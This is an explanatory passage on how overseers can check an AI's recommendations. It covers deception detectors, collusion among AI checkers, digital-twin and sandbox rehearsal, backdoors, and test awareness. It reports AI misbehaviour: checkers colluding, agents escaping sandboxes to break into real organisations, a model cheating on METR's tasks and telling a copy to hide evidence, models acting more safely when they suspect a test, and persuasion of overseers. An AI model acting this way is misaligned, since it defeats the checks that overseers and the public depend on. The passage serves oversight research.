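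The task was easier in the silent removals than in the other conditions because the same agent was the imposter throughout the game. The detector also needed thousands of examples in which the liar was already known. An overseer judging real advice has no such examples, unless they train their own liars and hope that a real one behaves similarly. Detectors can also fail when liars change tactics. A simpler detector that looked at pairs of words scored 0.99 out of 1 on early imposters but 0.02 on those that had evolved to evade it.

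### Whether the checkers might work together

Debaters, critics and detectors are useful only if they don't side with the AI they are checking. In an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently advanced AIs will side with each other. In his example, one AI designs molecular machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the AI that checks its designs secretly wants paperclips. The designer can commit to sharing the universe equally with any checker that approves its design. If the checker can verify that commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, both AIs do better by cooperating, and the people who set them against each other get nothing. The designer could hide the offer in the design, as instructions for a new AI that would divide the universe as promised.

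Yudkowsky says humans can't join such a bargain because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He says a human-level AI can't either, so the argument concerns systems well beyond that level.

Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, replies in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion depends on circumstances that people control:

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
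|---|---|
| few systems have to take part | many systems have to take part |
| it works even if some refuse | one refusal ruins it |
| the systems have similar histories and aims | their histories differ and their aims conflict |
| any system can message any other | information flows through a few narrow channels |
| they meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | each acts once and sees little |
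| they all know that this is their situation | they lack that knowledge |

Drexler adds that the conditions on the right are mostly good engineering practice anyway. Several different proposers give better answers than one, and several different critics find more mistakes. A model that developers have stopped training handles each problem afresh, with no past cooperation to reciprocate.

Narrow channels are the weakest part of this reply, because a checker has to read the design, and the design may contain the offer of a bargain. Drexler's stronger point is that if any one checker can expose a bargain, it has to satisfy all of them. Yudkowsky would answer that sufficiently intelligent systems can find a bargain that suits them all. The disagreement is about how well advanced AIs with different designs and little information could predict one another, and neither side has an experiment that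 settles it.

A company that checks its pumping schedules with three copies of the model that wrote them has only a few checkers, all with identical histories, which is close to Drexler's worst case. It could instead use models from different developers, start each one afresh, show it only the schedule and investigate any objection. But if ten checkers each independently object to 5% of sound schedules, about 40% of sound schedules will draw at least one false objection, and the engineer would have to investigate each of these objections herself.

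## Trying the recommendation in an emulated environment

Critics can only argue about what a schedule would do to the pipes. The engineer can also try it in an *emulated environment*, a working copy or model of a system in which people can carry out a recommendation without real effects. The company's computer model of its pipes is one example. If the model keeps taking in readings from the company's tanks and pumps, so that its state follows theirs, it is a *digital twin*. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment whose boundary should stop effects from reaching the outside world.

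A trial run can reveal faults that nobody thought to write a rule about. If opening two valves in the same minute sends a pressure wave down the main, a good enough model will show the wave. But the model will show only what follows from the physics and facts its modellers put in.

### Rehearsing a pumping schedule

For the pumping schedule, the engineer would do the following, in this order:

1. **Fix the recommendation.** She saves the schedule as a file and computes its *hash*, a short string that changes if anybody alters a single setting. On Monday, she loads the schedule only if the hash still matches. If the recommendation is a program, she also has to fix its version, its settings and any outside service it consults.
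2. **Copy the state of the real system.** The model has to start with the actual tank levels and valve positions, and without the pump that is away for repair. A schedule that is safe when the north tank starts at 80% might drain it from 50%.
3. **Write down the pass and stop conditions.** She might require every tank to stay between 40% and 95% full, and decide to halt the whole test if any command reaches a real pump. If she waits until she has seen the results, she may talk herself into thinking that 38% is fine.
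4. **Run it with variations and faults.** She starts with the forecast demand, then tries a heatwave, a failed pump, a burst pipe and some combinations.
5. **Run the same conditions without the recommendation.** A schedule that empties a tank when two pumps fail looks bad until she finds that last week's schedule empties it an hour sooner.
6. **Keep the record.** It should include the model version, the starting state and every run, especially the failures.

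*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) explains that the record matters because a report that leaves out the failed scenarios can make a test look broader than it was, even if every remaining result is genuine.

If the schedule fails, the engineer can send the results back to the AI and ask for another. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes such a loop for industrial plants. An AI proposes a move, a digital twin runs it, and a validator compares the outcome with the plant's limits. A rejected move goes back to the AI with an explanation. After a set number of failures, a cautious fallback policy or a human operator takes over.

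A pass is also weaker evidence when the AI has had more attempts. Suppose the test passes 5% of faulty schedules. An AI that produces only faulty schedules then has about a 19% chance of getting at least one through in four independent attempts, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

### Testing the advice or testing the adviser

The pumping schedule is just a list of settings. It can't detect that it is in an emulator, so the engineer is testing the same commands it will give to the real pumps.

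Emulation is less conclusive if the company wants the AI itself to run the pumps from hour to hour. The engineer can watch the AI in a sandbox for 300 emulated weeks, but in the real week that follows it will make decisions that nobody has tested. She has seen only a sample of its behaviour, and the AI may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

The two tests also need different kinds of isolation. A list of settings can't escape, so disconnecting the model from the real pumps is enough. An AI that can run programs and use a network needs a boundary that holds even when the AI does something unexpected.

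This is a good reason to ask for a fixed recommendation where one will do. But a fixed schedule can't adjust when a pipe bursts on Wednesday, so the company still needs its ordinary controls and somebody on duty.

### A simulated chemical plant

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) compared rehearsal with other ways of vetting an AI's advice. They built a simulated chemical plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and separates the product in a distillation column. Eight automatic controllers regulate the plant, and five of its pumps have a spare. Eleven interlocks act when a reading crosses a safety limit, and six of them shut the plant down.

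The AI does the job of an operator. It can change a controller's target or the feed rate, start a spare pump, call for emergency cooling or gas release, or do nothing. It can't override the interlocks. Vyas and Mercangöz gave it 20 emergencies, each with one to three faults, such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a pressure sensor that reads too low. Without the AI, 18 of the 20 ended with the plant stopping.

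They tried four fairly small language models and five ways of vetting what the models proposed:

- **No vetting.** The software carries out the first proposal that is a valid command.
- **AI judge.** A second call to the same model reviews the proposal.
- **Digital twin.** A copy of the plant runs each proposal for 30 minutes, and also runs 30 minutes of doing nothing. If no proposal restores normal operation, the software uses the best one that beats doing nothing.
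- **Fixed rules.** The AI has to submit a record that cites evidence from a trusted log, names the hazard and follows the written procedures. Nobody predicts what the action will do.
- **Rules and simulation.** A proposal that passes the rules also goes through a 30-minute simulation, which rejects it if the plant would cross a safety limit or come much closer to one than if nobody acted.

The AI had up to four attempts per decision. The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios:

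| Model | No vetting | AI judge | Digital twin | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

In the last row, the AI could act again every five minutes while the fault lasted. That version also diagnosed faults differently, so its numbers can be compared only with each other.

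For the first three models, nearly all the benefit came from having an AI operator. Stops fell from 18 to 7 without any vetting, and vetting changed the count by two at most, partly because seven of the scenarios were too hard for most configurations. Four of these involved a loss of cooling in the condenser. For those four, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single action the AI was allowed to take that would keep the plant within its limits, though a combination of actions might have. Vetting can't help when none of the proposed actions would work, and the sensible response in those cases is to call for help or shut down in an orderly way.

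With the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, fixed rules seemed to work very well and an AI judge seemed to make things worse. The judge was the same weak model checking its own work, so its failure isn't very surprising. The success of the rules is harder to interpret. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, Llama without vetting did nothing at all. Under the fixed rules, it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. A filter can only block actions, so it can't explain why a passive model began to act. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that filling in the required record, and getting feedback on rejected attempts, may have steered the model towards a usable command, but their experiment can't separate this from the effect of the rules themselves. In another test, they submitted proposals that deliberately broke the rules, and the rules blocked them in only 12 of 20 cases.

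Vetting by simulation helped most when GPT-5 nano could keep intervening, perhaps because the model then had more chances to do damage. In one scenario, a drum that collects liquid from the top of the column was leaking. Without vetting, GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's target level, so the controllers drew even more liquid out. The plant stopped about 23 minutes into the run, compared with 46 minutes when nobody intervened. With vetting, the software selected a plan that cut the feed and reduced the demand on the drum, and the plant kept running until the leak ended.

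Giving the AI more information was not a reliable substitute for testing its recommendations. In a follow-up on six of the failed scenarios, GPT-5 nano and a larger model, GPT-5 mini, sometimes still proposed drawing more liquid from a draining drum, even though they had been given the relevant facts.

Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination of model, vetting method and scenario only once, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be luck.

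### A twin that is never wrong

The digital twin in these tests was a perfect copy of the plant. It used the same equations and started from the plant's true state, including any faults. Vyas and Mercangöz say they did this to compare the vetting methods without modelling errors. But such errors are the main weakness of a real twin, so the tests left that weakness unexamined.

A real twin has to get its starting state from sensors. One of the faults in the experiment was a pressure sensor that read 1.2 bar too low, and a twin that relied on it would have started every rehearsal at the wrong pressure. Somebody would also have to specify which equipment had failed. The diagnostic program used for most of the runs ranked a genuine fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios. In the other six, a twin set up using the top diagnosis would have simulated a fault that had not occurred.

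So the digital-twin results are closer to a best case than a forecast. Even then, vetting with the twin did no better than no vetting for three of the four models when the AI couldn't keep intervening.

The researchers also paused the plant's clock while the AI and the twin were working. With Mistral 7B, a decision checked by the twin took 405 seconds on average, or nearly seven minutes. The plant stops about seven minutes after the pump that returns liquid to the column fails. Detecting that fault took up to two minutes in a separate test, so Mistral 7B's decision would have arrived after the plant had stopped. GPT-5 nano took about two minutes per decision and might have been in time.

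A 30-minute run is also too short to show some plant stops. When the plant's hydrogen vent gradually loses capacity, the plant takes nearly three hours to stop, so doing nothing would look safe if the run checked only for stops. The twin had to use earlier signs, such as whether the alarms would clear.

### Dry runs in a laboratory

Laboratory robots better illustrate what happens when the copy is imperfect. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a system built at Google that sits between an AI and a pipetting robot. Before the robot runs any block of commands, VERID copies the current state of the bench and runs the commands on the copy. It checks them again just before they go to the robot, in case the bench has changed.

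The emulator tracks how much liquid is in each container, which pipette tips are left, which plates have lids on and how much time has passed. This is enough to catch many expensive mistakes. In one experiment, the AI planned to lower eight tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so the emulator rejected the move. The AI then mixed the liquid with seven tips instead, leaving the eighth outside the trough.

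The new plan passed the dry run, but the real measurements were wrong. The eighth channel gave readings 28% to 47% lower than the others, as though its pipette were faulty. To find the cause, the AI repeated the mixing with tips two to eight and left the first one dry. The low reading moved to the first channel. The dry tip had given the correct reading both times. The mixing step, a workaround that had passed in the emulator, had coated the insides of the other seven tips with concentrated dye, which washed off later and added about 41% too much.

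Dry runs could not have found this, because the accounts did not include the film of dye inside a tip. Another experiment went wrong in a similar way. The robot was supposed to halve the concentration of a dye at each step, but for three of the four dyes it reduced it only by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5. The tips were working at the very bottom of each well, where dense dye had settled. A human operator worked this out from video of the wells. After the AI raised the tips by 1.5 mm and improved the mixing, the factor was between 1.92 and 1.99.

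Delley and colleagues used only food colouring and water, which are cheap and behave predictably. Blood, enzymes and living cells can stick, clump, decay or die, so a system that only tracks quantities would probably miss more problems with them.

### Rehearsing the recovery from a cyberattack

Computer networks are easier to copy than laboratories because the copy can run the same software as the original. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) uses such a copy to test an AI's plan for recovering from a break-in. Recovery involves stopping the attack from spreading, preserving the evidence, removing the attacker, repairing the weakness and restarting the services. A badly chosen command could destroy evidence or take down a working server.

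The system builds an isolated replica of the affected machines, for example from snapshots. It first uses a quick, simplified model of how the attack might spread to decide which machine to recover next. An AI then suggests commands for that machine, and the system runs them in the replica. If a command doesn't work there, the planner gives it an infinite cost and so never selects it.

Gao and colleagues tried three attacks on a small test network with five servers, and ran each method 50 times. Their system recovered the network about 90% of the time, compared with less than 75% for general-purpose models from four leading developers and between 50% and 65% for two earlier methods. They credit the rehearsals for the higher success rate, although they had also trained their model on records of 68,000 incidents, which must have helped.

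The test network was itself the digital twin, so the system rehearsed its commands and was scored in the same environment. A command that worked in rehearsal was bound to do well in the final measurement. A replica of a company's network might be missing an old server that nobody had documented, or the attacker might react. The recovery times that Gao and colleagues report also leave out the time spent planning and rehearsing, which a real attacker could use.

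### Fidelity and coverage

Tests in an emulator can be misleading for two reasons. The emulator may behave differently from the real system, as VERID's did with the film of dye, or the tests may leave out a condition that matters. *Fidelity* is how closely an emulator behaves like the real system in the respects that matter to the decision. *Coverage* is how much of the range of real conditions the tests include.

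An emulator can have high fidelity in one respect and low fidelity in another. Singh and colleagues want separate evidence for each, because a simulator that convincingly renders a robot gripping a cup may still get the force of the grip wrong. For the pumping schedule, the engineer mostly cares about pressure. She can run the model on last year's actual pumping and compare its predicted pressures with the recorded ones. Suppose the predictions are nearly always within 0.2 bar and the required minimum is 1.5 bar. If the lowest predicted pressure under the new schedule is 2.0 bar, an error of the usual size wouldn't take it below the minimum, but at 1.6 bar it could, so she couldn't tell whether the schedule is safe.

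That comparison covers only the ways the company ran its pumps last year. A very unusual schedule may put the pipes into a state nobody has recorded, where the model could be much less accurate. The model is therefore probably most reliable for schedules the engineers could have written themselves.

A twin can also become less accurate without anyone noticing. If a technician replaces a sensor with one that is calibrated differently, the twin will still appear up to date.

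A realistic test environment can still fail to cover the conditions an AI will meet in use. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described an example that TechCrunch reported. An AI agent called OpenClaw had worked well on her small test inbox, so she gave it her real inbox and told it to check with her before acting. It began deleting her messages without checking. She said the real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its working history, and that it lost her instruction when it did. If so, the test inbox may have been realistic in every way except its size, and more trials on it would not have revealed the problem.

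### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the AI recommends a program that controls the pumps, and the engineer tests it in 300 situations drawn at random from the company's records. If the program makes a sensible decision every time, she can be fairly confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, by the same calculation as for random software tests.

An error rate of 1% may be too high. A controller that makes a decision every five minutes makes about 105,000 a year, so more than a thousand of them would be bad.

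Now suppose the program has a fault that only one situation in 10,000 triggers. The chance that 300 random situations include at least one of these is

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 3%.

The engineer would almost certainly miss the fault, although it would appear about ten times a year in use. She would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it.

If the emulated situations don't resemble real use, the 1% is only the program's failure rate in the emulator. More runs make that figure more precise but can't make it apply to the real pumps, because any errors in the emulator affect every run.

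Testing rare conditions deliberately is often more efficient. With 12 pumps, 66 pairs could fail together. To test a weekly schedule, the engineer could make each pair fail at the start of each of the week's 168 hours. That takes 11,088 runs, or about three hours at one second per run. She would then know how the schedule performs under every one of those failures, at least in the model, whereas random runs might never include two failed pumps. But she couldn't turn the results into a failure rate, because she chose conditions that hardly ever occur. She needs random tests as well, and should keep the two sets of results separate.

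### A chain of evidence

A run in an emulator supports a claim about the real world only if several other things are true, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. A company might cite a million simulated runs when asked whether its simulator is realistic, but the number of runs does not show that it is.

Singh and colleagues propose a rule against this. The reviewer first states the claim *D*, then lists every kind of evidence whose failure would by itself undermine the claim. They offer 15 candidates, including fidelity of various kinds, range of scenarios, timing and containment. The reviewer grades each item *d* on the list as absent, weak, moderate or strong. If *e*(*d*) is the grade of item *d*, the claim can have a grade no higher than

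*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*).

If nobody knows how good some piece of necessary evidence is, the rule treats it as absent.

Researchers use SWaT, a physical testbed with real controllers and instruments, to develop detectors for attacks on water plants. Singh and colleagues consider a detector that does well there. The testbed gives strong evidence in several respects, because it records what happens in detail and contains the attacks safely. But a claim that the detector would protect another plant, with different equipment and different attackers, is weak, because the evidence that the results carry over is weak. The company can still claim that the detector worked on that testbed against those attacks.

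An AI agent's success with imitation websites and tools gets an even lower grade as evidence that the agent is safe to use with real accounts. If nobody has shown that permission controls would limit what it can do in those accounts, the safety claim is unsupported. The same applies to Yue's inbox.

The rule allows a claim about OperAItor's simulated plant but very little about real plants. Nobody tested it using a digital twin with errors or with the clock running during decisions, so no improvement to the list of scenarios would justify a broader claim about real plants.

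The rule is useful mainly for deciding what to do next. If the engineer has a well-tested model but hasn't tried any pump failures, another 10,000 ordinary runs won't raise the grade, but a few dozen runs with failed pumps might. She could also change the claim. For example, if the company fitted the old main with a mechanical relief valve that opens before the pressure gets dangerous, whether a schedule could burst the main would depend mostly on whether the valve works, which is much easier to test than a schedule.

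Singh and colleagues are modest about their rule, which limits how strong a claim can be but doesn't give a probability of safety. Because it uses the minimum grade, it wouldn't show whether several moderate weaknesses combine into a serious one. The grades also depend on judgement, and a company that wants a good grade may be tempted to leave an inconvenient item off the list. The rule forbids this, but someone independent has to check. Singh and colleagues graded several families of test environment against the claims people would want to make about real use, and none got a "strong" for realistic sensing, realistic machinery or evidence that results carry over to the real world.

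### When the sandbox leaks

Running an AI in a sandbox is safe only if the sandbox keeps it from reaching real systems, and in 2026 several sandboxes failed to do so. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. One of them, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

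The same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

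Singh and colleagues distinguish between harm that escapes from a test environment and interference with the evidence the test produces. The attack on Hugging Face was harm that escaped, and it could have led to interference with the evidence. An AI that knows how the scoring works can aim for the score, and its overseers would then learn less from a pass.

Containment gets harder as tests become more realistic. A delayed command in a pure simulation can only spoil the results, but once testers connect real equipment, it can start a motor. Singh and colleagues therefore want testers to be able to stop the test without relying on the system being tested. A physical switch is better than a stop command, which may arrive too late if it has to wait in the same blocked queue as the AI's own commands.

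An engineer who only wants to test a pumping schedule can avoid most of this by copying the list of settings, but not the AI, to a computer that has no connection to the pumps or the internet.

### Advice that has no good emulator

For some recommendations, nobody has a trustworthy emulator. Suppose an AI advises the town to double the price of water in summer. To emulate this, the company would need to model how thousands of households would respond. Their response would depend on their incomes and gardens, newspaper coverage, and whether they think the increase is fair. The town has never doubled its prices, so the company has no record to test such a model against.

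Markets are harder to emulate because other people adapt. To predict the price of night-time electricity, a model would have to predict how many other water companies will also move their pumping to the night, and those companies may be asking the same AI. Past prices are a limited guide because they come from a time when nobody had this advice.

Drugs are difficult to emulate mainly because their effects can take years to appear and models of the body leave so much out. Delley and colleagues note that when researchers design new proteins to attach to a target and keep only the designs that the best prediction software ranks highly, 60% to more than 80% of them typically still fail in the laboratory. Whether a protein attaches to its target is a fairly narrow question that a laboratory can answer quickly. Predicting whether a drug will damage the liver after ten years of use involves far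 more biology, and it would take years to check an emulator's predictions.

A poor emulator can still be useful for rejecting advice. If a simple spreadsheet shows that the new water price wouldn't cover the company's costs even if every household kept using as much as before, the town doesn't need a model of human behaviour to turn the proposal down. If the spreadsheet shows a profit, the town still doesn't know how households would respond to the price, and would have to find out from a small trial with real customers.

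## Harmful recommendations that pass the checks

The new water price can do harm later even if its trial goes well. Some harmful recommendations pass a check by luck, and the overseer can estimate how often that happens. But an AI that keeps trying, or that acts differently when somebody is watching, can get a harmful recommendation through far more often than the overseer would expect from the check's error rate.

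### Trying until something passes

Suppose the engineer's check passes one faulty schedule in ten. If the AI submits 20 faulty schedules and their chances of passing are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

If the AI knows what the check is, it can make the 20 attempts privately and submit only the one that passes, so she sees a single schedule that passed the first time.

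When a problem is harder, a larger share of the recommendations that pass a check are faulty, because fewer of the AI's proposals are sound. Suppose an AI proposes schedules, and the check passes every sound one and a tenth of the faulty ones. If half the proposed schedules are sound, about 9% of those that pass are faulty. That share rises to about 91% if only one proposed schedule in a hundred is sound.

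The engineer can hold back a second check that the AI never sees and use it once, on the schedule that passed the first. If the second check also passes one faulty schedule in ten, but misses different faults, the chance that a faulty schedule passes both is about 9%. But if she asks for another schedule whenever one fails the second check, that check becomes part of the search too.

An exact check needs no precaution against repeated attempts. No wrong Sudoku grid ever passes, however many the AI submits. A random check needs more rounds if the AI can make many attempts. Twenty rounds of coin tosses can miss a wrong matrix product about one time in a million, so an AI that submits a million wrong products could have a better than even chance of getting at least one through. Forty rounds would reduce that chance to about one in a million.

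A search can also find plans that fool the instruments. Hubinger and colleagues discuss an AI that predicts what a camera in a vault will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the predicted picture is the same as if the diamond had stayed, so someone who chooses plans by their predicted pictures might choose the thief's. Similarly, a pumping plan that jams a pressure gauge at a normal reading would look excellent to an engineer who only compares predicted readings. She needs at least one measurement that the plan can't affect, such as a technician's reading from a separate gauge.

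### Cheating on METR's tasks

METR (2026) ran into this problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

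Sol sometimes raised its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task didn't allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating attempts as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remain for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

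Someone who looked only at the scores would have got the largest figure. Even the lowest figure could be too high, because it counts any cheating that METR missed as success. It could also be too low, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks it was caught cheating on if it hadn't cheated. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate might be different in another test.

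METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught other incidents. It would be more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to hide them. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence. (OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

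In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argues that training an AI against a detector of dangerous thoughts partly makes its thoughts safer and partly makes the dangerous ones harder to detect. An overseer faces much the same problem if she adds a rule for every trick she catches and then asks the same AI to try again. METR therefore credits OpenAI for avoiding training against the model's chain of thought.

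### Backdoors that no test can find

A recommended program, such as a pump controller, could pass every test and still behave badly on a rare input that its author chose. A few tens of thousands of random runs will probably find a fault that one situation in 10,000 triggers, but no practical number of random runs will find a fault that only one particular 20-digit number triggers.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the maker of a program can sometimes hide a *backdoor* in it from every practical test. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a program that decides who gets a loan. The bank tests the program on applications it has held back and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it work out how to get any application approved with a very slight change, perhaps to the last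 few digits of the amount. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

In one of their theorems, a bank can run the program but can't look inside it. The firm can add a backdoor to any such program, and the bank has no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered program and the original differ. The proof assumes that secure *digital signatures* exist. These let a phone confirm that an update came from its maker, because only the maker can sign the update but anyone can check the signature. Much of the internet depends on this assumption.

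In the other main result, which is more surprising, the bank can see everything, including the program's weights and training data. The firm runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. No efficient procedure can then tell the altered program from one trained honestly, if certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as researchers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two fairly simple training methods, but not for those behind today's large language models.

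These theorems show what a dishonest author could do, not that any existing AI contains a backdoor. The bank may still be able to make a backdoor useless without finding it. One method, which Goldwasser and colleagues analyse, is to add random noise to each input. Rounding every loan to the nearest £1,000 would have a similar effect on a signal hidden in the last few digits. But the bank has to know how large a change the backdoor uses, and a firm that expects this defence can design the backdoor to use a larger one. Training the program a little further may not help, because the backdoors based on signatures can survive it.

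If the bank can write a check that applies to each decision, that check is more dependable. If a separate program rejects every loan above five times the applicant's income, a backdoor in the first program can't get such a loan approved. The water company can also check each command from its pump controller against the tank limits before the command reaches a pump.

Some backdoors are also easier to uncover than these theorems suggest. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If the model can learn the trigger from those examples, so can a defender who has the model's weights and just as many labelled examples. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way. Experiments with four language models were consistent with this.

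But a defender may have no examples of the trigger until somebody has used it. The result also doesn't cover an author who chooses the program directly, as an AI does when it writes a pump controller.

### When an AI suspects a test

An AI can behave differently in tests and in use even if it has no backdoor or plan to deceive. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models eleven tasks in which something in the scene made an ordinary request dangerous. In one, an operator asks a laboratory robot to combine two stock bottles that, according to the records, contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. The models had the information that revealed the danger in every version of the task.

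The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of cases when Alt asked in a chat what a robot should do, and carried it out in 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. The increase came from the three models whose weights anyone can download. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. The other three showed no measurable increase. In 73% of all unsafe cases, the model had pointed out the danger before it went ahead.

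So a safe answer in a chat may be weak evidence of how the same AI would act when controlling equipment. If the company wants an AI to run its pumps, it has to test the AI on that task. Eleven tasks are a small sample, though, and the robot was simulated.

Where Alt could read the models' reasoning, they also voiced suspicion that they were being tested, in 19% of the dangerous tasks that took a single answer and 6% of those with continuous control. DeepSeek acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The other two open models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. Suspicion didn't always prevent unsafe action, since DeepSeek poured the bleach in one of the cases where it suspected a test. If suspicion makes a model more careful, such tests underestimate the danger in real use, but something else about those cases might explain the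 difference.

Ordinary safety tests are easy for an AI to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether records of its own conversations came from tests. It correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of the conversations from each group of standard tests, and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. The format often made the answer obvious, for example when a question looked like part of an exam.

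Their alternative is to take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 then suspected a test about as rarely as it did in real use. The method also gave better predictions. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For banned content alone, such as sexual material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of prompts that had caused trouble before.

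The predicted frequencies were less reliable. One type of misbehaviour was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had looked something up. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times in 100,000 conversations, but it did so 35.2 times, about 21 times as often. They mostly blame differences between their simulation and the real system. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the frequencies would stay the same as the previous model's worked about as well overall.

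Testing can also miss rare disasters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

A test is harder to disguise when it involves something that seldom happens in real life. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute imitated a real coding assistant so closely that three models could barely tell its ordinary tasks from real use. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models could still recognise as tests the tasks that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. When one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoned before answering, it mentioned unprompted in 36% of cases that it might be in a test.

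Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. They point out that their tests could have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it. The models they tested are about a year old, and newer ones may be better at recognising tests.

More tests of the same kind can't settle the matter, because an AI that is always safe and one that is safe only when it suspects a test would produce the same test results. Santos-Grueiro (2026) shows in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* that an AI's behaviour can differ between tests and use only as far as its internal workings contain information about which of the two it is in. An AI with no such information would have to behave the same way in both.

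Santos-Grueiro therefore trained models to ignore the clues. This reduced the bad behaviour without making the models measurably less useful. But in some cases the clues were still detectable inside the model after the bad behaviour stopped. In others, the behaviour came back when he trained harder against the clues. He recommends looking inside the system as well as testing it.

An overseer who can't see how an AI reaches its recommendations can test it on real work by thoroughly examining a few of its daily recommendations, chosen at random after it has made them. The AI can still hold back a harmful recommendation until a day when the damage would be done before anyone checked, so she should examine any recommendation that could cause serious harm before she acts on it.

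### Persuading the overseer

An AI can also get a bad recommendation accepted by changing the mind of the person who checks it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first experiment, members of the public rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated it again.

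The toughest human opponents were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI moved ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did. After the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, they were still about four points behind it.

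In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. An overseer can impose the same limits. But even under those limits, the AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, who had prepared for weeks, and moved people's ratings by nearly 10 points.

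The participants were members of the public discussing politics, and an engineer may be harder to persuade about pipes she knows well. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller, but still present, among people who knew more about the topic. Changing someone's rating by a few points is also a much smaller effect than getting them to approve something dangerous.

Still, the AI argued for whatever position the researchers gave it, so an overseer's confidence in the advice is weak evidence that it is good. The engineer can ask a colleague who hasn't read the AI's argument to apply the test she wrote down beforehand. She can then use the AI's explanation to find things to investigate, but it can't lower the standard.

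### Forecasts that come true because people read them

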